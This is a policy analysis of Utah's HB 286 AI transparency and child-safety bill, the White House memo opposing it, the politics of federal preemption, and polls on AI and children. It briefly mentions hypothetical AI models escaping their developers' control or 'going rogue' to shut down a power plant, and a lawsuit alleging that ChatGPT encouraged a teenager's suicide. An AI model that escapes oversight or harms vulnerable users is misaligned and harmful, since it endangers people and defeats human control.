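# Political risks for the White House of opposing Utah's AI child-safety bill, HB 286

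## Utah's HB 286 and the White House memo against it

HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, was a bill in the Utah Legislature's 2026 session that would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and for protecting children who use their chatbots. Its sponsor, state Representative Doug Fiefia, is a former Google employee and a Republican, and his party controls the legislature. On February 12, 2026, President Donald Trump's White House told the legislature's leaders in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Two months earlier, the president's AI adviser had said publicly that the administration would not target state rules on children's safety. Congressional elections were less than nine months away, and critics, including some conservatives, warned that the White House was antagonizing its own voters.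 The strength of that warning depends partly on what the bill contained and what the administration had promised, and accounts at the time were often unclear about both.

### What the bill required

Fiefia drew on the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. Raine's family alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged him, according to public radio station KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

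The bill went well beyond chatbots and children. The version that a House committee endorsed, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defined a "frontier developer" as anyone who had used at least 10^26 computing operations to train an AI model, a level that only very large training runs reach. The heaviest duties fell on "large frontier developers," which together with their affiliates had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with one powerful model and little revenue would have faced little more than bans on misleading statements about risk and on punishing whistleblowers.

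The bill required large developers to write, publish and follow a public safety plan for "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable risk that a model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. In the plan, a company had to describe how it tested for such capabilities, what it did about them, how it used outside assessors, and how it kept others from stealing its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The bill set no technical standard, so each company would choose its own safeguards and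 then have to follow them. Outside experts did not have to review the plans themselves, as the AI newsletter Transformer clarified in a correction to *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

The child protection plan worked the same way. It applied to large frontier developers that ran a chatbot with at least one million monthly users, if those users were likely to include minors. These companies had to assess and reduce the risk that the chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. Before putting a new or substantially changed model into the chatbot, they had to publish a summary of their child-safety assessments and the results. This duty covered any general-purpose model in the chatbot, even one below the 10^26 threshold. The bill did not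 ban particular chatbot features or require age checks.

A company had 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company had 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety agency. The state attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Employees who faced retaliation for reporting dangers, either internally or to the state, could sue and win reinstatement and double back pay. Large developers also had to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Companies could black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

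The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee voted 8–0 to back the bill on January 27, 2026, with two members not voting, according to the committee report (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

Much of HB 286's text came from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states. SB 53 has practically the same computing and revenue thresholds as HB 286, a near-identical definition of catastrophic risk, and the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, but it does not require a child protection plan. Utah's bill also made more events reportable. For example, theft of model weights counts in California only if it leads to death or bodily injury, a condition HB 286 did not have. Utah's whistleblower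 rules were broader too, covering threats to a minor's health or safety as well as catastrophic risks. In a few places, HB 286 required less than SB 53, which makes every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, publish basic facts about each new model and makes the large ones review their safety frameworks every year.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 and signed amendments to it in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments added California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, the same figures as in HB 286, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents, but the final law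 lacks whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires no child protection plan.

Observers disagreed about how much Utah's additions mattered. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, in the newsletter Model Republic, called the bill "light-touch" because companies would mostly be following rules they had written themselves. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning Utah think tank, told the Deseret News (2026) that HB 286 went further than the California and New York laws and that companies would find its extra requirements very difficult to meet. The bill's reporting requirement lends his view some support, because "severe emotional distress" is a loose standard and a chatbot with millions of young users could produce many conversations that arguably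 meet it. The company would have to report each one within 15 days of discovering it.

### Preemption and the December 2025 executive order

Preemption is the constitutional principle that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. How much state law a federal statute displaces depends on its wording. FOSI's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (2026) explains that a narrow clause displaces only state laws that strictly conflict with federal rules, whereas a clause covering any state law that "relates to" a subject could displace nearly everything states have passed on it. A president cannot void state laws alone. After Trump's order, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) told its clients that state AI laws stay enforceable unless Congress or a court acts.

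Trump's allies in Congress tried twice in 2025 to pass such a law. In the spring, the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations into its budget bill, with narrow exceptions. The Senate Commerce Committee's June 5 text would instead have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). Neither version became law. In the fall, supporters tried to attach a ban to the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders had left it out by early December, according to *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025), an article on the Institute for Family Studies' site. A draft executive order had leaked on November 20. Trump and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, announced on December 8 that an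 order was coming, and Trump signed it on December 11, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Trump made the administration's case for a single national rule in the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that the United States is in a race with its adversaries over AI and that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He added that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that some state laws in effect regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Sacks made the same case in public. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that at the signing he counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and over 100 already passed. In remarks carried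 by Webull, he also warned that the industry could end up building "50 different AI models for 50 different states" while China raced ahead.

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so Trump turned to other means. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. States with laws on that list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Sacks and the president's science adviser were to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the administration's policy.

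### What the child-safety exemption covers

The order exempts child safety only in the section on that draft law, not in the sections on lawsuits, the list of onerous laws or federal funding. In that section, Trump instructed his advisers that their recommendation to Congress "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on certain subjects, the first of which is child safety protections. Read literally, the exemption limits only what the White House asks Congress to do, so the administration could still sue a state over a child-safety law or withhold money because of one. Even in the proposal to Congress, the exemption protects only "otherwise lawful" state laws, so officials who believe that a disclosure rule violates the First Amendment could argue that the exemption never covered it.

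Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, pointed this out soon after the signing in *Tomorrow's Mess*, an essay reposted by the National Education Policy Center. Mock wrote that Sacks would decide whether a state law on children and chatbots became a target, and, citing conversations with governors' offices, accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors about it. The Center for American Progress, in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, likewise argued that the order fell short of the administration's promises on child safety. Others read the order more generously. ZwillGen summarized it as explicitly carving child safety out of "federal preemption efforts," which a client could easily take to include the lawsuits.

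Sacks had encouraged the generous reading. Before the order came out, he wrote in a social media post, *ONE RULEBOOK FOR AI*, that preemption would not apply to state laws on child safety. That matches the order's text. At the signing ceremony he went further. He said the order gave the administration tools to push back on the most excessive state regulations, but "kids safety, we're going to protect, we're not pushing back on that," in the words Hendrix recorded. The order, however, does not exempt child-safety laws from those tools. A state legislator who heard Sacks had good reason to think that a child-safety bill would be left alone.

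### The memo

*Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a one-sentence memo to Utah from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles the president's relations with state and local governments. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and viewed it as "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." It cited no provision of the bill, no federal law and no amendment that would have met its concerns.

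The public learned of the memo on Sunday, February 15, from Axios' *Scoop*, which identified the recipient as Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. Some later accounts, such as the law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update*, mistake this for the date the White House sent the memo. Axios also reported that White House officials had spent two weeks privately urging Fiefia to drop the bill. According to one source, they offered no changes that would make it acceptable, and an official said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

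Utah's legislative leaders gave their own reasons. Senator Mike McKell, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them when KUER asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's unease about a state using its laws to tell the federal government what to do on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The bill's text gives these concerns little support. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and companies could leave details out of what they published if national security required it. Cullimore made a more substantial objection, telling the Deseret News that states do better to regulate particular uses of AI, such as chatbots for children, than the development of the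 underlying models. Fiefia denied that the bill touched development. The bill would not have dictated how engineers built models, but the public safety plan would have covered a company's internal use of its models before customers had access to them.

Only part of the administration's case for one national rule applies to HB 286. The worry about start-ups hardly applies, because the bill reserved its main duties for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The bill also did not require anyone to alter a model's answers. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger, because HB 286 would have added another state office to report to and a child protection plan that neither California nor New York requires. However, Fiefia had copied much of the rest from California and had let the Utah office accept alternative procedures once equivalent or stricter federal reporting rules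 existed. The administration also had strategy to consider. Axios noted that disclosure laws of this kind could become a de facto national standard just as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption, and a Republican state adopting California's model would have made that more likely.

The memo did not breach the executive order, which restricts only the proposal to Congress and does not stop the White House from lobbying against a state bill. It is much harder to reconcile with what Sacks said at the signing. A commentary in the Deseret News (2026) treated the exemption as a compromise with Trump voters who had opposed the order, and accused the White House of having "abruptly reneged" on it. In March an unnamed White House official responded in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the White House had never told a state it could not enact child safety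 protections, but did not address the memo specifically. The administration's best defense is probably that HB 286 was only partly a child-safety bill, and that Sacks never promised to spare rules on cyberattacks and weapons. But officials gave up that defense by calling the whole bill unfixable. If they had objected only to those rules, they could have asked Fiefia to remove them and keep the child protection plan.

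HB 286 did not become law, and the tracking service BillTrack50 shows it filed among the House bills not passed on March 6, 2026.

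## The argument that opposing the bill would cost the White House support

In the week after Axios reported the memo, Veronica Irwin argued in Transformer that the White House was taking a political risk by opposing HB 286, mostly because the bill looked so unthreatening. It was "fairly light-touch" legislation from a Republican in a deep-red state, and AI companies did not seem particularly worried about it. Its backers had also pitched it as a child-safety measure. Irwin wrote that Trump's base "reliably rallies around" child safety, and cited a poll in which large majorities of both parties' voters put children's safety ahead of the industry's growth.

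Irwin's prediction was more cautious than her headline, which called the campaign a "risky war." She wrote only that there was "a risk" of a backlash, and did not say which voters might turn against the White House, how many, or in which election. As evidence, she cited a second poll, of Utah voters, and a public objection from the state's governor. Much of the article was instead about whether the White House would accept any AI law at all. Irwin noted that pressure on state lawmakers had already worked in Democratic states and left open whether it would work in Republican ones.

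The claim about the industry is the weakest of her reasons. The friendly comments from AI companies that Model Republic collected were about California's SB 53. Anthropic endorsed that law, Meta called it a "positive step," and OpenAI welcomed a provision letting a federal law replace the state's reporting rules. These comments don't show what the companies thought of HB 286's child protection plan, which California does not require, and the same issue of Transformer reported that Meta had launched two new super PACs for state politics. It is also unclear whether a light touch would have won over David Sacks. MeriTalk reported that he granted that Republican states' AI proposals generally had "a lighter touch" than Democratic ones but still objected to the patchwork of state laws.

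Irwin also quoted Michael Toscano, who directs a technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Toscano said officials had taken a "potentially negotiable" bill and made the fight over it "existential." Once they had called the bill unfixable, Fiefia had nothing left to offer them, and any Republican who still backed him was openly defying the president's staff. Toscano thought officials did this deliberately to make such bills "as painful as possible" for Republican legislators. Fiefia was calmer about the memo, telling KUER that he saw it as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue," but as a Republican running for higher office, he had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump.

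### Other versions of the argument

Toscano and his colleagues took the argument furthest. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll*, he and Grant Bailey predicted that HB 286 "will be popular with voters" and wrote that the White House appeared to have broken its promise to leave child-safety laws alone. The Deseret News commentary that accused the White House of reneging also came from the institute, which lists it as *The White House is wrong* (2026). It appealed to Utah's Republican lawmakers, who still had more than a week to pass the bill. It told them that loyalty "should go both ways" and that voters would support them if they passed it. The next day, Toscano and Jason Van Beek wrote in the magazine Compact that choosing Utah as the first major target exposed the administration's talk of reining in "woke" Democratic states as a "canard."

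Others criticized the memo without forecasting a loss of votes. Justin Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argued from conservative principle in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). He shared the administration's dislike of heavy-handed regulation, but wrote that child safety and consumer protection have long been state responsibilities. He also warned that if American governments wrote no rules, global companies would follow European and Chinese ones. He thought officials should have proposed fixes if the bill had flaws. Model Republic complained of inconsistency, because Sacks had praised New York's governor for bringing her state's bill closer to California's but gave Fiefia no credit for starting from the same model.

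Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, responded with a statement, MacKenzie's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*. In it, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way," but did not mention elections. Carson added the electoral warning in March, when he told Bloomberg Government that the White House had influence but "in the end, the voters will prevail" (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026). By June he was saying the "political risk" for leaders now lay in ignoring public demand for safeguards, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

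A former member of Congress urged Utah's legislators to pass HB 286 in an opinion piece for the Deseret News (2026), citing the bill's popularity with voters. The piece did not mention Trump, Sacks or the memo.

### The authors' interests

Nearly all of these writers wanted HB 286 to pass, and several worked for organizations that campaign for laws like it. The Institute for Family Studies has been a fierce supporter of Trump, according to KUER, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan. But it runs the polls it cites and has outside funding for its AI work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, lists a $550,000 grant to the Institute for Family Studies for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" (*Institute for Family Studies*, 2026).

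Carson, a former Democratic congressman, has a more direct stake because he co-founded Public First Action, an advocacy group tied to three political action committees that support candidates who favor AI safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the group, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

Transformer is a news outlet, but it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is also a major funder of AI safety work. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) discloses this and states that funders have no say in its stories. The Utah poll that Irwin cited came from the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group whose chief executive spent seven years at the same foundation.

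That group was also working to pass the bill. It hired lobbyists in Utah, including a former Republican speaker of the state House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. It commissioned polling with another advocacy group, Encode, which gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign shortly before he introduced the bill. Encode then paid for mass text messages urging Utahns to press their representatives. The Examiner presented all this as left-wing influence on a Republican state. It is relevant here because groups that supplied evidence of a possible backlash were also paying to create one.

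### What would have to be true

None of the authors spelled the argument out step by step. For the memo to cost the White House support among voters, five things would have to hold:

1. Many voters worry about what AI does to children.
2. They see HB 286 as a child-safety measure.
3. They learn that the White House opposed it, and they blame the White House.
4. For some of them, this outweighs party loyalty and the other issues they vote on.
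5. They, or the officials who represent them, have some way to make the White House pay.

The authors gave plenty of evidence that voters worry about AI and children, since almost every version of the argument cites a poll.

They gave less evidence that voters saw HB 286 as a child-safety measure. Fiefia promoted it that way in a press release, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. But the official summary in the Utah Legislature's text says the bill concerns "transparency and whistleblower protections for frontier artificial intelligence models," and opponents could point to that. State Senator Daniel McCay, whom Fiefia was challenging in a Republican primary, noted in an Associated Press story in The Journal that the bill went beyond child safety and said it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business." Even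 voters who accepted Fiefia's description might not have wanted the state to act. Derek Monson of the Sutherland Institute, a conservative Utah think tank, wrote in Utah Policy's *Guest opinion* that Utahns hold parents primarily responsible for children's safety with AI and put government low on the list, though they also generally support some regulation.

Those who made this argument assumed that voters would notice the memo, but none cited evidence that ordinary Utahns had heard of it. The bill's supporters were spending money to tell them about it. The Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, paid a "few thousand dollars" to rotate digital billboards around four sites in downtown Salt Lake City for a week, according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026).

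One of the billboards read, "Hey, David Sacks. Stay away from our AI transparency bills." The group's policy director, Melissa McKay, complained of "an unelected Silicon Valley adviser," and Encode sent text messages blaming "an unelected White House bureaucrat." Targeting an adviser was sensible in a state full of Trump voters, because voters could object without turning on Trump. It also makes lasting damage to the president less likely, since voters who blame an adviser can keep supporting the president, and advisers leave. By June the Deseret News (2026) was calling Sacks Trump's "former AI czar."

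Only the Institute for Family Studies addressed whether the issue outweighs others for voters. The Deseret News commentary reported that Trump voters in Utah prefer candidates who would hold AI companies accountable for harm and oppose those who would give the industry special treatment. But someone can prefer such a candidate, other things being equal, and still vote based on immigration, prices or party.

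### Four possible costs

Those who made this argument tended to use words such as "backlash" and "risk" for several kinds of political harm at once. Whether anyone could hurt the White House politically for opposing the bill depends on the kind of harm.

Most obviously, opposing the bill could lose Republicans votes in the November 2026 congressional elections. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, called AI an "emerging wedge issue" that candidates could exploit, and argued that Trump's December order defied voters in Republican and Democratic states alike. A commentary in The Fulcrum likewise urged Trump to listen to his base and stop targeting state laws. But the Utah memo was unlikely to lose the party a seat. Trump was not on the ballot, so an angry Utah Republican would have had to stay home or vote for a Democrat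 to punish a candidate who might have had nothing to do with the memo. Most Republican candidates in such a heavily Republican state could also lose some votes and still win. Races were closer in competitive states, but voters there were even less likely to have heard of HB 286.

Voters could more plausibly act on the issue in Republican primaries, where they can punish one Republican by choosing another. Fiefia's challenge to Senator McCay was an unusually direct test, because Fiefia had sponsored the bill and McCay was glad it had died. Still, one state senate seat matters little to the White House unless politicians elsewhere take the result as a warning.

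Republican officials could also break with the White House. They follow legislation for a living, so they would know about its opposition to the bill without seeing a billboard. In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Such defections can hurt an administration even if few voters care about the issue. But they are poor evidence that voters do care, since a legislator may object because he thinks states should govern themselves.

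Finally, opposing the bill could make members of Congress trust the White House less in negotiations over a federal law. The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, which would require the votes of nearly all Republicans and, in the Senate, probably some Democrats. One thing it could offer them was a promise to spare child-safety laws. Members who thought it had broken that promise in Utah could insist on a tightly written exemption or refuse to negotiate. This could happen even if no voters had heard of HB 286, and it fits what Toscano and Model Republic wrote better than a prediction about elections does.

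There was resistance in Congress. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republican members disagreed in March about what AI meant for voters and children. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, told the Deseret News in June that she had "worked hard" against proposals, pushed by Sacks, to let states impose only the most limited restrictions. But preemption had already failed twice in Congress in 2025, so the memo may have added to the resistance but did not create it.

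### Reasons to expect little damage

The simplest objection is that few voters follow state bills, least of all one that never reached a final vote. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, had it set aside during floor debate, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Even Fiefia's own campaign suggests that AI was not foremost in people's minds. The Associated Press reported that when he met Republican activists at a small gathering in someone's home, they talked about other issues and he brought up AI himself. Carson would answer that voters do not need to know about HB 286, because they are "angry about AI and want something done about it." That may be right, but the danger to the White House would then come from its AI policy as a whole, and the Utah memo would be one example that an opponent might put in an advertisement.

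The memo may also have achieved a lot with little effort. It took one sentence and some conversations with Fiefia, and McKay told Axios that it caused enough confusion "to doom" the bill. Axios reported in March that fear of angering the White House was holding back AI safety bills in several other Republican states, and the Associated Press attributed stalled bills in Louisiana and Missouri to the administration's resistance. Carson told Bloomberg Government that this works because the White House needs to intimidate only the few leaders who control a "choke point," such as a governor or a speaker.

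However, some state officials probably sided with the White House because they agreed with it, not only because they were deterred. Florida's House speaker, who refused to take up Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, said he agreed with the White House. Officials also resent being pressured. One Republican state legislator complained to Axios in April about "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be."

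Finally, the White House could make up for the memo with a child-safety law of its own. When Axios asked about the billboards, an official replied that the administration "fully supports child safety," and officials told Bloomberg Government that they favored protections for children but wanted the rules to come from Washington. Trump had already signed a federal law against nonconsensual AI deepfakes in 2025. If Congress passed a popular law protecting children from chatbots before November, Republicans could campaign on it, and few voters would remember Utah. But Congress had little time. Irwin estimated in February that it had about four months before midterm campaigning took over, and in mid-June the Deseret News still described it as "stumbling" over the administration's plan. State legislators would also be harder to win back than voters if the new federal law overrode their own laws.

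## Polls on AI and children, nationally and in Utah

Irwin opened her article in Transformer with a poll, writing that 89% of Trump voters and 95% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 want Congress to put child safety ahead of "tech industry growth." The percentages are right, but the pollsters did not ask anyone to choose between the two.

### The nine-to-one poll

In September 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) and the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 voting-age Americans which of two things "should be a higher priority for Congress right now." One was "preventing states from passing their own AI laws," because such laws might burden tech companies and slow the industry's growth. The other was passing "guardrails" to keep children safe from harms linked to AI, including suicide, sexual exploitation and addiction. Michael Toscano and Ken Burchfiel reported in the IFS's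 *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* that 90% of respondents chose the guardrails.

The less popular option was therefore preemption, with growth mentioned only as a reason for it. Irwin may have taken her looser wording from IFS itself. In a Deseret News (2025) article that September, Toscano and his colleague Jared Hayden described the choice as between protecting children and "fostering tech-industry growth." Model Republic followed the question more closely, writing that Americans would rather have Congress address chatbot harms to minors than preempt state laws.

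Even when described accurately, the question favored one answer. IFS contrasted the suicide of children with a burden on tech companies, and left out Trump's and Sacks's arguments for preemption, such as competition with China. Congress could do both of the things the question presented as alternatives, which is roughly what the White House said it wanted, but voters who agreed with that had no way to say so. The question was also about guardrails from Congress, so the answers don't show whether voters wanted Utah to pass its own. The order of the questions may have affected the answers too. If IFS asked them in the order it lists them, respondents had just answered one about chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors.

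Only two of the 2,000 respondents said "I don't know," which is remarkably few for a question about preemption. Pollsters who asked voters to weigh safety against speed or growth in other ways found more uncertainty:

- Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules.
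- Echelon Insights put a choice close to Irwin's version to 1,022 voters in May 2025, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Voters could prefer an approach focused on protecting kids and teens online or one that "generally avoids regulation in pursuit of economic growth and innovation."
- For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a group that favors AI regulation asked 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026 to choose between mandatory safety standards and a deregulatory approach.

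| Survey | Chose safety | Chose the other option | Unsure or neither | Safety's share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | 90% | 10% | almost none | 90% |
| Vigers and Lall | 80% | 9% | 11% | 90% |
| Common Sense Media | 86% | 7% | 7% | 92% |
| AI Policy Institute | 78% | 14% | 8% | 85% |

Among people who picked a side, the split was close to nine to one in nearly every survey. IFS left so little room for doubt that it probably added about ten points to its figure, but this did not create the lopsided result. Gallup's question was the fairest of the four because it gave the downside of each option, and 79% of Republicans still preferred to keep the rules. Gallup did not mention children, so voters seem to prefer caution even without the child-safety label that HB 286's supporters thought so valuable.

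Pollsters with no stake in HB 286 have found similar views. Fox News polled about 1,000 registered voters, who ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that people in both parties believe the government has done too little to regulate AI.

The other three questions in the September survey involved no trade-off. On one, 96% of Trump voters and 93% of Harris voters agreed that companies should be prohibited from offering chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. Among Trump voters, 88% supported letting families sue over harms such as a child's suicide, and 92% thought AI companies should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and IFS gave these respondents no counterargument.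 Still, support this high leaves little doubt that Republicans want some legal protection for children. It is weaker evidence of support for HB 286, which did not ban sexual chatbots or let families sue.

### The December survey and its Utah sample

IFS ran a larger survey in December 2025, using a different polling company. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, write that they tried to make every question as neutral as possible, and that some respondents complained of a bias in favor of AI. They surveyed almost 6,200 voters, including more than 500 in Utah, with a national sample and larger samples in six states.

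The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) reported on a poll in which respondents had to choose which of four descriptions best matched their view of AI. In Utah, 31% called it a big threat, 39% called it concerning, and 30% called it intriguing or exciting. IFS combined the first two groups and reported that 70% of Utahns had a negative view, nearly the same as the 71% it found nationally.

That total depends heavily on counting "concerning" as negative, and on the lack of a neutral option. Morning Consult offered one when it polled 802 registered Utah voters on May 15–18, 2026, for the Deseret News and the University of Utah's Hinckley Institute of Politics. It asked, "How would you rate your feelings towards the use of AI?" 38% were positive, 37% negative and 25% neutral. Half of Republicans were positive, compared with 23% of Democrats. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can like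 using a chatbot and still worry about AI's effects on society. But the second makes it hard to describe Utah's Republicans as hostile to AI. Among people with negative feelings, the most common concerns were jobs (65%), AI as a source of news (57%) and K-12 education (52%).

IFS also showed voters a quotation from Sacks without naming him. In it, he says the country should do everything it can to help its AI companies win, which means "getting a lot of red tape out of the way." In Utah, 30% agreed, 29% disagreed, and the rest, the largest group, took neither side. The institute wrote that the quotation "polled low" there because only 30% agreed. Nationally, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Voters liked a statement from Pope Leo XIV about moral discernment much better, but it was also harder to object to.

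The results most relevant to HB 286 are about harm. IFS described five things an AI system might do and asked whether the company should face "major financial fines or penalties." Nationally, 70% said yes if the system had convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it had given instructions to a terrorist and 69% if it had gone rogue and shut down a power plant. Support fell to 58% for a major error in a legal case and 43% for wrong answers to a student's study questions, so voters evidently did not want to penalize AI companies for every mistake. In Utah, majorities favored penalties in four of the five cases, and Toscano wrote in the Deseret News that more than 70% wanted companies held seriously liable for major damage to infrastructure or serious harm to people.

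From this, IFS predicted that HB 286 would be popular. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because IFS had asked about fines for the harm itself, whereas HB 286 would have fined companies for failing to publish or follow their safety plans. A conservative who supports fining a company over a child's death might still object to requiring safety plans in advance.

The Utah sample is also small. With 500 respondents, the 95% margin of error for a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or about ±4.4 percentage points. If half of the respondents favor one party, the margin for those 250 people is about ±6 points. Pollsters weight their samples to match the electorate, which usually makes the real margins somewhat wider. The sample is large enough to show that a clear majority of Utahns want companies punished for serious harm, but too small to reliably measure differences of a few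 points. Irwin wrote that Trump voters overwhelmingly back child-safety rules for AI and that "Utah's are even more so." But on liability, Toscano and Stone found that voters in the six states were only a few points above or below the national average, and a gap that small among Utah's Trump voters could easily be chance.

The September and December surveys show how much wording matters, even with the same sponsor. In September, 90% agreed that families should be able to sue if an AI product contributed to harms such as suicide in their child. In December, when IFS had tried harder to word the survey neutrally, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, and 70% wanted major penalties for a chatbot that talked a teenager into suicide. Support on the question that mentioned suicide was 20 points lower in December, though the comparison is not exact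 because the remedies differ.

Voters objected even less strongly to ordinary chatbots. In December, 63% opposed letting children have AI companions, counting the 23% who would allow exceptions. Another 30% accepted companions as long as they did not replace human friends.

Eight in ten parents of public school students wanted more AI guardrails for their children in a National Parents Union (2026) survey, according to Vilcarino (2026) in Education Week. Echelon Insights conducted the survey of 1,511 parents on February 12–18, with a margin of error of ±2.6 points. But when IFS asked parents what troubled them about their children's future, more chose health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of schools (47%) than the way technology is changing childhood (39%) or AI's effect on job prospects (38%). IFS did not offer AI's effect on children's mental health as an answer, as Toscano and Stone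 acknowledge, so these figures may understate concern about AI.

### The poll that came with the bill

Only one of the Utah polls dealt directly with what HB 286 would do. When Fiefia introduced the bill in January, the press release in Utah Policy said that "a staggering 90% of Utah voters support the bill." But further down, the release describes the 90% as voters who favor requiring AI developers to adopt "safety and security protocols" for managing critical risks and protecting children, and 76% favor this strongly.

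The release does not name its pollster, but it almost certainly describes a January poll that the Deseret News attributed to Public Opinion Strategies, a Republican firm. The release and the newspaper both reported that 71% of Utahns worried about too little regulation. The firm conducted the poll for the Secure AI Project and Encode, which were both lobbying for the bill. IFS cites the same survey in a footnote as having "polled HB 286 directly," so the 90% figure in the release, the Deseret News article and the IFS analysis is a single finding.

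According to the Deseret News, more than 90% of voters supported every component of HB 286, and around 80% did so strongly. Neither the release nor the article gives the sample size, the margin of error or the full text of the questions. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project later told the Washington Examiner that support was 91% among both Republicans and Democrats. Pollsters may well have described each part of the bill to voters, but voters who like every part as supporters describe it can still turn against the whole bill after hearing from opponents.

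The wording in the release would be hard to oppose. It combines two aims, managing critical risks and protecting children, so a voter who cared about only one would still say yes. It leaves out any cost, penalty or objection from industry or the White House. It also makes the bill sound stricter than it was, because a voter might reasonably have taken "safety and security protocols" to mean standards set by the state rather than plans the companies wrote themselves.

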